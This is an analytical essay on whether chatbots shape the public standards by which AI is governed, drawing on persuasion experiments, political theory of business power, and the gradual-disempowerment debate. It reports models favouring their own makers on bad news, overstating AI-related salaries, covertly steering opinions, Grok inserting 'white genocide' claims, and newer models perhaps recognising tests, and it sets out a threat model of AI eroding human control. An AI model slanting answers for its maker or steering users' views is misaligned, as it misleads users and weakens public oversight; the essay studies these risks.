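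Talking to a chatbot about something else seems to do less to opinions about AI in general. In April 2023, when many people had barely used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues gave some of their 220 participants a short conversation with one. Any effect on feelings about AI was limited in scope, as the title of their paper indicates: *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. Participants' trust in the chatbot on Velez and colleagues' service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the first month, though there was no group of non-users for comparison. The covert arguments about basic income had no clear effect on attitudes towards AI.

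Surveys differ on whether people who use AI more have a better opinion of it. According to *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), Americans who used generative AI in 2024 expected more good from it than non-users of similar age, education, income and politics. Using it may have made them more hopeful, or hopeful people may have been quicker to try it. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which young Americans used AI more than any other age group and were also the most likely to expect it to harm society. Young people differ from older people in many other ways, such as how much a change in the job market could hurt them, so this does not show that using AI makes people dislike it.

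Public demand for AI regulation remains strong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support for it in seven countries, with more support among people who knew more about AI. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 77 per cent of respondents were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent were worried about the risks, so many must have felt both. These findings are evidence against a large, general softening of opinion so far, but they cannot rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows how strict people would want the rules to be now if they had never used AI.

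In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI. The researchers supplied these messages, but a chatbot could give similar ones to anyone who asked about data centres.

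No published experiment appears to have followed people through months of ordinary AI use and then compared how strictly they and a group of non-users want AI regulated. That would be the most direct test of whether using AI changes the standard people set for it. Such an experiment is becoming harder to run because non-users are increasingly rare and probably unusual in other ways.

### How models talk about AI and their makers

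AI's influence on opinions about AI matters more if the models lean one way. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. That may be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

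Trabelsi and colleagues therefore also asked the models for estimates they could check. Using American government records, they matched jobs in AI with other jobs of the same occupation, industry, pay level and state. The models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11 per cent and those of the matched jobs by 3.5 per cent. When the researchers changed only the job title to one that mentioned AI, the estimate rose by about 10 per cent, although the real difference between such pairs was under 3 per cent. All 11 models erred in the same direction, and they also overestimated the number of students completing AI courses by more than they did for similar computing courses.

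Such estimates could affect the politics of AI indirectly. Someone who takes an AI degree on a chatbot's advice gains a reason to want the industry to grow, and may come to see strict rules as a threat to her job. The study included no users, so this is conjecture.

Some models also respond more favourably to bad news about the company that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other language models then graded how favourable each answer was. The comparison adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to its rivals, and 0 would mean equal treatment.

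| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | no clear evidence of any |

A DeepSeek model was given a report that DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI, and was asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. In one of the more extreme answers, it replied that the allegation alone was not a reason, and that OpenAI also faced lawsuits over data. Both points are defensible. Finke and Casper found the favouritism only by comparing thousands of answers, and a user who saw only one would have had little reason to suspect it.

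The researchers could not tell what caused the favouritism. A company might train for it deliberately or produce it by accident by training on its own employees' writing, or it might have some other cause. At all four companies the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test. The result also depends on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by 2035. Two recent GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the question included OpenAI's name.

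Understating a firm's misconduct mostly misleads people about what the firm did, while advising that an incident does not call for regulation suggests what they should demand. Finke and Casper included questions about both misconduct and regulation but measured only the answers, so nobody knows how far such answers change readers' minds.

### Companions and the case for AI rights

People who form relationships with chatbots might come to want different things for AI, including legal protection. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, a companionship app, and found a clear difference in how far they thought chatbots should have rights. But people who already saw machines as possible friends may have been more likely to choose Replika, so using it may not have caused the difference.

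In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, general-purpose chatbot. By the third week, these users saw it in much the same way as they saw their own companions, so perceptions of a chatbot can change within weeks. However, all of these people already had companions, and seeing one chatbot differently is very different from demanding AI rights. An experiment that randomly gave companions to people without one, and later asked about rights, would be much more informative, but none seems to have appeared yet.

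Companion users are also still a small group. The Pew survey reported by The Next Web found that 4 per cent of Americans used chatbots for companionship. A group this small can hardly move average opinion, but it could campaign on a question few others care about, as users of GPT-4o did when OpenAI withdrew the model.

### One steering hand or many

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could quietly steer millions of people. Their experiment suggests that one company would find this difficult on a single subject, because subtle steering persuades few people and everyone notices blunt steering. Users can also ask a chatbot from a rival company, which has no reason to promote the same claim.

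Chatbots shift average opinion more when most of them push in the same direction. Suppose six chatbots have equal numbers of users and each moves its own users' opinion of a proposed AI law by two points. If three push towards the law and three against it, average opinion stays the same, though people end up further apart. If all six push against it, average opinion falls by two points, but comparing one chatbot's users with another's would not reveal the fall.

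The models behaved more like the second case on the policies that Hewitt and colleagues tested. Six models from six companies moved opinions in very similar ways, even though participants found some of them much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This could have happened without the companies coordinating, since their models learn from much of the same text and, on some subjects, may be giving people the same relevant facts.

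Favouritism towards one company would therefore affect opinion about AI differently from an enthusiasm for AI that chatbots share. Someone who wants a franker account of xAI's troubles than Grok gives can ask Google's model, and may notice what Grok left out when she compares the answers. But if she asks a second chatbot whether to retrain for a career in AI, she will probably get the same encouragement, and may take the agreement as a reason to believe it.

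## Citizens whose wants are shaped by those they should control

Chatbots give an industry a new way to influence the people who should control it, but the problem is much older. Elections should make governments do what citizens want, and markets should make firms produce what customers want. Both are control loops with people's wants as the reference value. If politicians and firms help to form those wants, they partly set the reference values that should control them.

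### Manufactured will

In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of a 1942 book, the economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked the idea that the people decide political issues by electing representatives to carry out their will. For that to happen, citizens must have a definite will, formed independently of pressure groups and propaganda. In national politics he found mostly a "manufactured will", which he called "the product and not the motive power of the political process".

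His explanation starts from how little most people's political opinions affect their own lives. A lawyer studies a brief closely because his work depends on it, but he reads political news uncritically. Bridge players concentrate because every mistake shows at once and everyone knows who made it. A voter thinking about foreign policy gets no such correction, so repeated slogans and pleasant associations can sway him as they do in advertising. Experience protects him better when he shops. A pretty girl in an advertisement can't keep a bad cigarette selling forever, because smokers can try it for themselves, whereas voters can't try out a war before choosing one.

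Politicians, firms or idealists can manipulate what voters want. Control becomes circular only when the manipulators are also the people voters should control, for instance when a party persuades voters to want a war and then wins an election by promising it.

Schumpeter admitted the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is hard to draw. He counted the desire for shoes as genuine, even though shoemakers' advertising may have helped create it, because people know what they want from a shoe and long experience has corrected many of their mistakes. A want can therefore come from outside and still be genuine. He relied on crowd psychology, advertising and his own observation, and did not measure how much of the public's will was manufactured. He expected citizens to judge better in local affairs and to respond promptly where their own money was at stake. He also thought more frequent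 referendums might show the limits of manipulation more clearly.

### Wants that depend on production

Economists usually defend higher production by pointing to the wants it satisfies. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that this defence fails if production also creates the wants. Production can create wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, or actively, through advertising. He compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who keeps collecting money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians to fill them.

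If wants grow as fast as output, people may be no better off with more goods, because the gap between what they want and what they have stays the same. The gap between tolerated and actual harm can likewise stay the same while both rise. Galbraith added that a want cannot be very urgent if advertising had to create it, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food.

Friedrich Hayek answered John Kenneth Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people would want few of the things they now want if nobody produced them, but pointed out that this is just as true of novels and music. Nobody longed for Jane Austen's books before there were novels, and schools teach children to enjoy literature, yet it would be absurd to conclude that literature is worth little.

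This refutes the claim that created wants are unimportant, but not Galbraith's more modest point that a producer can't justify a product merely by citing a want that the product created. The novel can be defended on several other grounds.

Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each firm tries to, but its success depends on its rivals' efforts, the example of other consumers and many other things. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

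Competition protects people when firms want different things from them. Carmakers compete over which car people buy, but none has a reason to promote buses. Rival AI firms may likewise all prefer the public to want weak rules.

### Lindblom's circle

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, helped to develop pluralism, which dominated American research on political power after the war. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, describes the original theory as holding that many elites compete, that most people have some political resources and that no single resource, such as money, gives excessive power. Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) argued that business was an exception. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sets out the argument in detail, and it runs roughly as follows:

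1. Firms make decisions with large public consequences, such as where to build factories and which technology to use. Customers can refuse to buy a product, but they have little say in most of these decisions.
2. Voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation, but governments cannot order firms to invest. They have to offer inducements, so officials defer to business even if nobody bribes them.
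3. Citizens can try to restrain business through elections. However, firms also take part in politics, with more money, better organisation and easier access to officials than other groups.
4. Firms use these advantages to influence what citizens want. Mostly they confirm what people already believe, and they help to keep subjects such as corporate autonomy and the distribution of wealth off the political agenda.
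5. Citizens therefore try to control business using preferences that business has helped to form.

The second step could be true without the fourth. A government might defer to firms even if its citizens had formed their wants independently. Control would then fail, but it would not be circular.

Lindblom's main evidence was that voters had not demanded central planning or much greater equality of income and wealth in any Western democracy, though many would apparently have gained from redistribution. He found it extraordinary that "masses of voters vote very much like their elites". General conservatism seemed a poor explanation, because attitudes to sex, marriage and dress had changed greatly. He also pointed out that firms spent large sums on politics, and that people who hope to rise socially have good reason to adopt the views of those above them.

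This evidence has other possible explanations. Voters may have rejected central planning because they expected it to work badly, as Lindblom did. Some people oppose redistribution because they think it is unfair. Lindblom could reply that society taught them to think so, but that is equally true of people who think redistribution is fair. He was more cautious than some of his readers, and called for serious research into whether the circle existed. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, he also thought that deference and indoctrination were failing and that workers were demanding more.

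The oil company Mobil responded to the book with a large advertisement in *The New York Times*. According to Blokland, Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to answer, learned that he would have to buy an advertisement too, and could not afford one. The episode is a good example of unequal access to the public, but it does not show that Mobil's advertisement changed readers' minds.

### When firms disagree, and when they unite

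Pluralists replied that businesses rarely all want the same thing. For example, steelmakers want tariffs on foreign steel, while carmakers want cheap steel from anywhere. Lindblom accepted that firms disagree on ordinary questions but held that they largely agree on the grand ones, such as private ownership.

David Vogel's *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987) added that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy depends on investment decisions and underestimated politicians' means of influencing firms. It also argued that business is not the only group that needs inducements to do its job. These objections mainly concern why governments defer to firms, so they do little to settle whether firms shape what citizens want.

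In *American Business and Political Power*, Mark Smith studied American lawmaking since the Second World War and found that business tended to lose when it was united, unless it had public support. The issues that unite firms, such as air pollution and tax rates, also attract the most media attention. Wilson (2001) explains in a review of the book that united business usually faces well-organised opponents who turn the public against it. If business had largely controlled what citizens wanted, it should have won these fights most easily.

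But Smith also concluded that firms had moved public opinion somewhat in their favour by giving more money to sympathetic think tanks from the 1970s on. Wilson warns that this finding is fragile, because public opinion is hard to measure and may have shifted for other reasons. Together, the results suggest that business partly shapes the public's standard, but far from entirely.

Lindblom later gave a reason why partial independence might be enough. In a 2000 interview in Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he recalled students who said their parents bought lettuce without looking at the price. He would answer that about 5 per cent of shoppers watch prices closely, enough to keep shops in check. He wondered whether an equally small group of active citizens might improve a democracy, though he suspected he was being too optimistic.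 The comparison is imperfect because careful voters can still lose an election, whereas careful shoppers lower the price for everyone.

### Representatives who help to form what they represent

These arguments assume that citizens could form their wants before bringing them to politics. According to Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), the political theorist Lisa Disch finds the same assumption behind the common belief that representatives should respond to their constituents' existing interests. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, Disch (2012) argues that representatives help create the interests they claim to speak for.

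Suppose people near a planned data centre worry separately about noise, water and electricity bills. A candidate starts to speak for "residents against the data centre" and proposes a ban. She has given them a common cause and perhaps a demand that none of them had thought of. If they vote for her because she supports the ban, they are judging her by a standard she helped to form.

On this view, it makes little sense to condemn an influence merely because it shaped what people want, since unions, parties and environmental campaigns all do that. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) instead proposes judging representation by its reflexivity, which is roughly how far the political system as a whole encourages people to object to what others claim on their behalf.

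This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a public untouched by influence, but a weaker one to Lindblom, who complained of a "rigged, lopsided competition of ideas". If every side shapes people's wants, it matters a great deal that some sides have the resources to do far more of it than others. Reflexivity also doesn't specify exactly when leadership becomes manipulation.

### Regulators who come to share an industry's outlook

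An industry can also change the standard that officials apply while the public's wants stay the same. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014) used the term "cultural capture" for the process by which regulators come to share the industry's views. This can happen without bribes or promises of a later job. Kwak argued that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with high status and people they know socially. American bank regulators had many of these ties to bankers before the 2008 crisis.

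A captured official sincerely believes that she is serving the public, which makes the capture hard to prove. An official may also agree with the industry because its experts are right. One way to check for capture is to see whether she finds the same argument as convincing when a consumer group makes it.

AI regulators are vulnerable to cultural capture because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for the firms that make them. A regulator who needs their help to decide what to test may also pick up their sense of which risks are serious and which are normal. She could then enforce her rules strictly and still be more lenient than the public would want.

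### AI money on both sides

In the United States, AI firms and investors now fund opposing political campaigns over AI regulation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single, lighter national framework instead of a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

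Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless stronger federal laws replace them. Both sums date from well before the November elections, so they are not campaign totals.

The split supports the pluralists, since AI firms do not all want the same rules. But the sums were very unequal, and much of the money on both sides came from the industry. A debate between two groups of AI firms could leave out rules that neither group wants, which is how Lindblom thought subjects disappeared from the agenda.

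The sums also don't measure how far anyone's wants have changed. An advertisement that attacks a supporter of AI regulation over taxes may help defeat that candidate without changing any voter's view of AI. Such an advertisement weakens the public's ability to enforce its standard. Only messages about AI, including what chatbots tell their users about it, can directly change the standard.

### Proposing rules in the open

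In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading AI firms. Governments would be able to block risky training, and firms would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

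David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means that a regulator serves the industry it should restrain. Critics of large firms often add that these firms welcome costly rules because smaller competitors cannot afford them. A rule can have this effect and still protect the public, so the charge alone does not show that the measures are bad, but it is a reason to examine who would bear the costs of each one.

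An open proposal differs from hidden influence because people know who is making it and what he stands to gain. They can discount his arguments, ask his rivals and compare his plan with others. Amodei's plan would also tighten the rules.

Even an open proposal can shape what people want. If legislators spend a year arguing over whether a waiting period should last 60 or 90 days, they may never seriously consider a year, or no waiting period at all. A firm that proposes a moderately strict rule early enough may prevent a stricter one. Whether this happens depends on how many others have the time, money and expertise to propose alternatives.

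### Voters against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

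These results are hard to reconcile with a closed circle. Many of the voters had presumably used chatbots, and the industry had money and a strong interest in winning, yet it lost almost everywhere. As Smith's findings would suggest, a visible fight over pollution and household costs put business at a disadvantage.

The votes are weaker evidence about AI as a whole. They were local referendums on matters that affect people's own money, where Schumpeter would have expected voters to know their own minds. A family can notice a higher electricity bill without an expert's help, and it cared about bills long before it had heard of AI. It has no comparable standard for how often a chatbot may mislead its users or how much testing a new model needs. Someone could also consistently vote against a data centre and want no limits on the models that run in it.

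Ballot measures also tend to appear where opponents are already organised, so the fact that the industry lost nearly all of them does not mean it would lose nearly everywhere.

### Which way the public's standard is moving

National polls also show little sign that Americans are becoming content. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. These results are consistent with the 2026 international surveys, which found broad support for regulation.

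Firms have therefore not persuaded the public to stop asking for rules. This counts against the strong form of Lindblom's circle, in which citizens rarely make demands that business dislikes. It also counts against the expectation that people will grow more relaxed about AI simply by using it, since use spread rapidly over these years.

However, concern, like complaints, largely measures the gap between how AI behaves and what people will accept, so it can rise while their standards stay the same. Answers to "Is the government doing enough?" have a similar weakness, because they depend on what the government is already doing. The rise in concern between 2021 and 2023 could reflect stricter standards or the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the news that followed.

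To track the standard itself, pollsters would have to ask the same question every year, such as how many dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations would be too many for a medical chatbot. If people said five one year and eight the next, their standard would have loosened, even if just as many still called for regulation.

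## Whether collective control survives

Suppose pollsters did ask the same question every year, and found after a decade that people would accept eight dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations instead of five. Suppose too that the law now allows eight and that medical chatbots give eight. People are getting what they ask for, so they seem to be in control of the technology. A sceptic could reply that they may have lost control of it, and argue as follows:

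1. A group controls a system only if what the system does depends on what the group wants.
2. That dependence must not run through wants that the system itself produced.
3. AI will increasingly produce the wants by which people govern AI.
4. So people can lose control of AI while elections, regulators and obedient AI systems all work as designed.

Nobody in this argument breaks a rule and no AI disobeys an order, so checking that every institution functions will not answer it.

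### What would have happened otherwise

Whether someone controls an outcome depends on what would have happened if she had wanted something else, which philosophers call counterfactual dependence. A man who orders the sun to rise each morning always gets what he wants, but he doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun would also have risen if he had ordered it to stay down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. Collective control is the same kind of dependence for a group that acts through its institutions.

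Control of this kind comes in degrees. If people came to want five fewer dangerous answers and the system then gave four fewer, the dependence of its output on what they want would be 0.8. Control can also be fast or slow, and it may hold for small changes in what people want but not for large ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but notes that the number doesn't show how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest.

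How much control people lose when AI shapes their wants depends on what it pulls them towards. Suppose AI accounts for four-fifths of the public's standard and people's independent views for one-fifth. If AI only gets people used to whatever it delivers (habituation), then, as in the anchor model, a change of five in their independent views eventually changes the outcome by five. If AI instead pushes everyone towards a fixed figure that suits its makers (persuasion), the same change moves the outcome by only one. In general, if AI's share is s, the outcome's dependence on independent views is 1 − s under persuasion. Under habituation it stays at 1 until s reaches 1, when it falls to zero. "Increasingly" in premise 3 is therefore enough to weaken control under persuasion, but not under habituation.

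### Wants that someone else put there

The case for premise 2 rests largely on thought experiments about manipulated people. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) imagines a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work. One night, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She does what she wants, but it is tempting to say she isn't responsible for it.

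Frankfurt resists this temptation too, provided that the woman wholeheartedly endorses her new values and they fit the rest of her mind. He also appears to have accepted that a brainwashed twin is as free as an ordinary one. Anyone who agrees, and applies the same view to control, can reject premise 2, but must then accept that the woman is as responsible as a killer who made himself one.

Mele excuses her because four things are true together. For years, her old values had ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. Manipulators then changed them suddenly and radically without her consent. Finally, she either can't bring herself to act otherwise or could do so only by drawing on values that the manipulators supplied. To pass the test, a person only has to lack a history of this kind. Mele doesn't require a good history, because he wants to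 allow for Athena, an imaginary being who springs into existence with a full set of values and can drop any of them at will.

According to Mele, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also think people must make the mechanisms behind their actions their own by taking responsibility for them. A person does this by seeing that her choices have effects and that others may fairly praise or blame her, and by basing these beliefs on evidence. Mele responds with the imagined case of Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next day Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit for this, even though his new belief isn't based on evidence.

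By Mele's test, a public influenced by AI would usually remain responsible for its decisions. The influence is slow, most people chose to use the products, and some people keep their older values and can argue from them. Laws and libraries also preserve standards that most people have forgotten, whereas the woman's old values are gone. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement can also be extended to a public. A public owns its standards if it regards its rules as its own doing and accepts blame for them, but not if it thinks the rules simply come from software.

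Children who grow up with AI have no earlier standards for it to overturn, so Mele's test doesn't apply to them. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that someone whose whole character was fixed by a designer at the start of life can still be responsible, while someone who is directly controlled by a manipulator later is not. On that view, a generation could be fully responsible for standards that AI gave it.

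But responsibility differs from control. Suppose the manipulators leave town after one night. The woman's conduct again depends on what she wants, and if a friend's argument moves her, she will act differently. If the manipulators instead return every night and reset her values, nothing she learns during the day affects what she does the next day. She has the same values with the same origin in both cases, but she controls her conduct only in the first.

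Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute that matches this difference. Some philosophers think that manipulated people seem unfree because they lack ultimate control over their actions, and others think it is because manipulation has damaged their capacities. The nightly visits destroy the capacity to change one's mind and keep it changed. For groups, premise 2 is therefore more convincing in a narrower form: dependence on people's wants does not amount to control if the system restores those wants whenever other reasons change them.

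### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for premise 3. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because these systems need people to do the work and the thinking. If AI does both more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, and people's ability to steer them weakens, even if no AI ever seeks power.

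Their account of culture is the most relevant to what people want. They treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it, and one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI could remove that limit by creating, choosing and passing on ideas itself, including ideas that spread because machines handle them easily.

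In one small example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved in early 2023 as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to become wary of new tricks the way they slowly became wary of spam email. The result need not look bleak, and they compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

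Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. This is a bigger problem than they acknowledge, because they call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies people's preferences. A culture that taught people to want whatever AI provided would therefore count as perfectly aligned. They suggest looking instead at how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. That is sensible, but it replaces the public's standard with someone's judgement of what is good for the public.

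The section on states mostly describes a different failure. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law with some discretion. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that taxed AI firms and automated its police could likewise ignore voters. In the control loop, this blocks the public's action without changing its standard. The standard is at risk where politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

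Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy state might rein in the economy, or a healthy culture might rein in the state, can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both policy and attitudes. Relieving the strain on one system can also add to the strain on another. If the state supports everyone whose work AI has replaced, those people depend on the state just when it no longer needs them. If the state protects culture by deciding what may circulate, it gains power over how citizens understand the world. Giving citizens more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

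Sharma and colleagues describe another way values could change, through ordinary work. People who work with AI may produce things that express values they would not have expressed alone. If they also outcompete people who work without AI, those values will spread through important work without anyone having argued for them.

### Critics and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment thesis either require AI that pursues the wrong aims or end with a few people holding power over the rest. He argues that even if AI supplies most of what people read and watch, people with money will still decide what sells. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish.

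In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kulveit replied that this takes consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely sets them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore shapes the demand for it. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. They may, but owners who earn money from attention will want whatever holds it. Copying those who flourish also works only while people can recognise flourishing, and a culture can change what counts as doing well.

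Davidson suggests dealing with the problem as it emerges, since a gradual danger gives people time to understand it. This is good advice for most slow dangers, but less so here, because the standards of the people who would have to notice the danger are changing too.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis himself. In it, people come to accept AI pursuing its own ends. They prefer assistants that play down the risks, take warnings as attacks on their status, and eventually firms no longer sell assistants that would warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still doubts that such large changes will happen.

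Some alignment researchers expect future AI, if it is well aligned, to solve the problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit answers that powerful companies or governments will probably build that AI, and that weaker AI will by then have changed these institutions and their incentives. The weaker AI would therefore have already influenced the process that gives the future AI its aims.

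*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the thesis includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people also interpret what happens to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters bargained and went on strike over AI in 2023. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. Countries also regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

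The American votes against data centres support Jedlička, and Kulveit and colleagues say too little about resistance. But Jedlička also expects some people to grow attached to AI and defend it, and does not estimate which response will prevail. Resistance over jobs may not extend to standards that people no longer notice.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes the thesis seriously in *Gradual disempowerment* but is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. This view seems right, particularly for premise 3. Chatbots have persuaded people strongly in paid conversations but hardly at all in passing remarks, and most people still want AI regulated. Present evidence neither confirms nor rules out the premise, which is a forecast about stronger systems and longer exposure.

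### Every want has a cause

If having wants that came from outside ruled out control, nobody would ever have controlled anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a similar argument by Galen Strawson. People choose what seems worth choosing to them, so to be ultimately responsible for a choice, they would have to be responsible for the fact that it seemed worth choosing. That would require an earlier choice, and so on back to an impossible act of creating themselves. Some philosophers reply that this standard is too demanding, and that being able to change oneself is enough.

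*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that everyday influences also often bypass people's judgement. Even philosophers who think this bypassing matters need not hold that it always removes responsibility.

This objection defeats premise 2 as the sceptic first stated it, for much the same reason that Hayek could defend a taste for novels even though other people had helped form it. It does not refute the narrower form of the premise. A woman may like her house at 20 °C because her mother did, but if she begins to prefer 18 °C, her furnace does not change her preference back to 20.

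### Rival systems might cancel out

Rival AI systems may push people in different directions and leave the average standard where it was. One reader of Davidson's essay makes a hopeful version of this point, using the court of Louis XVI as an example. The court read Voltaire, who wrote against its interests, because no writer on its own side was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if only 1 per cent of the systems that produce content argued for human control, they might be as engaging as the other 99 per cent, and people might prefer their message.

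People might equally prefer to hear that all is well. Competition also offers little protection against leanings that rival systems share, and few firms supply the market. According to Chin and colleagues, three companies provided an estimated 88 per cent of businesses' paid API access to language models by late 2025.

Rivals also don't prevent habituation if they all have the same error rate. If every medical chatbot gives eight dangerous answers in 10,000, people will get used to that rate whichever chatbot they choose. A single rival that gave two would help a great deal, because it would show that a lower rate is possible. Competition therefore removes most of the danger from any one firm's influence, but little of the danger from flaws that all firms share.

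### Approval on reflection

People might later be glad of how AI changed their standards. 80,000 Hours notes that humanity could one day willingly leave the future to AI systems it considered worthy descendants. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI could make many decisions better than people, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over those decisions could be a grave mistake.

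These are arguments that losing control may be worthwhile. A patient has good reason to agree to an anaesthetic, but she does not control the operation. People's approval shows that they still have control only if they could have refused and their refusal would have changed the outcome. If an AI assistant would have persuaded them again after they refused, their approval is another want that AI produced.

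So the objection can rebut the sceptic's implied complaint, that something bad has happened, without refuting the sceptic's conclusion. It also refutes the conclusion wherever people sometimes reflect, refuse and get their way.

### Hunger, pain and bills

Chatbots cannot make people content to starve. Davidson expects that people's strong instincts against dying would limit how far a culture hostile to human beings could spread, at least while people have money to spend. Direct experience of harm also keeps many ordinary standards from shifting, as it did for the voters who opposed data centres because of their electricity bills.

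Other harms are too rare for anyone to judge from experience. If one in 10,000 of a medical chatbot's answers were dangerous, a woman who asked it 100 questions a year would get a dangerous answer about once a century. If five in 10,000 were dangerous, she would get one about every 20 years. She could not detect the difference, and might not recognise a dangerous answer if she got one. She needs statistics to know the rate, and she needs to know what rate is achievable before she can decide what is acceptable, but she may get both kinds of information from AI.

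Bodily needs therefore rule out the most extreme version of the argument, in which people could come to want anything. They also protect standards for harms that people feel and can trace to a cause. They do much less to protect standards about rare errors, privacy or who should decide, which make up much of AI governance.

### Control intact, slow or gone

Despite these objections, the sceptic still has a case when AI systems share a bias, keep pulling people's wants back, and cause harms that nobody can easily feel. Even then, three outcomes are possible.

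Collective control is intact if the outcome closely and quickly follows people's independent reasons, even if AI once helped form their views. Control is offset and slow if those reasons take years to change the outcome, and the outcome settles some distance from what people would otherwise accept. Control is lost if no independent reason has a lasting effect on the outcome.

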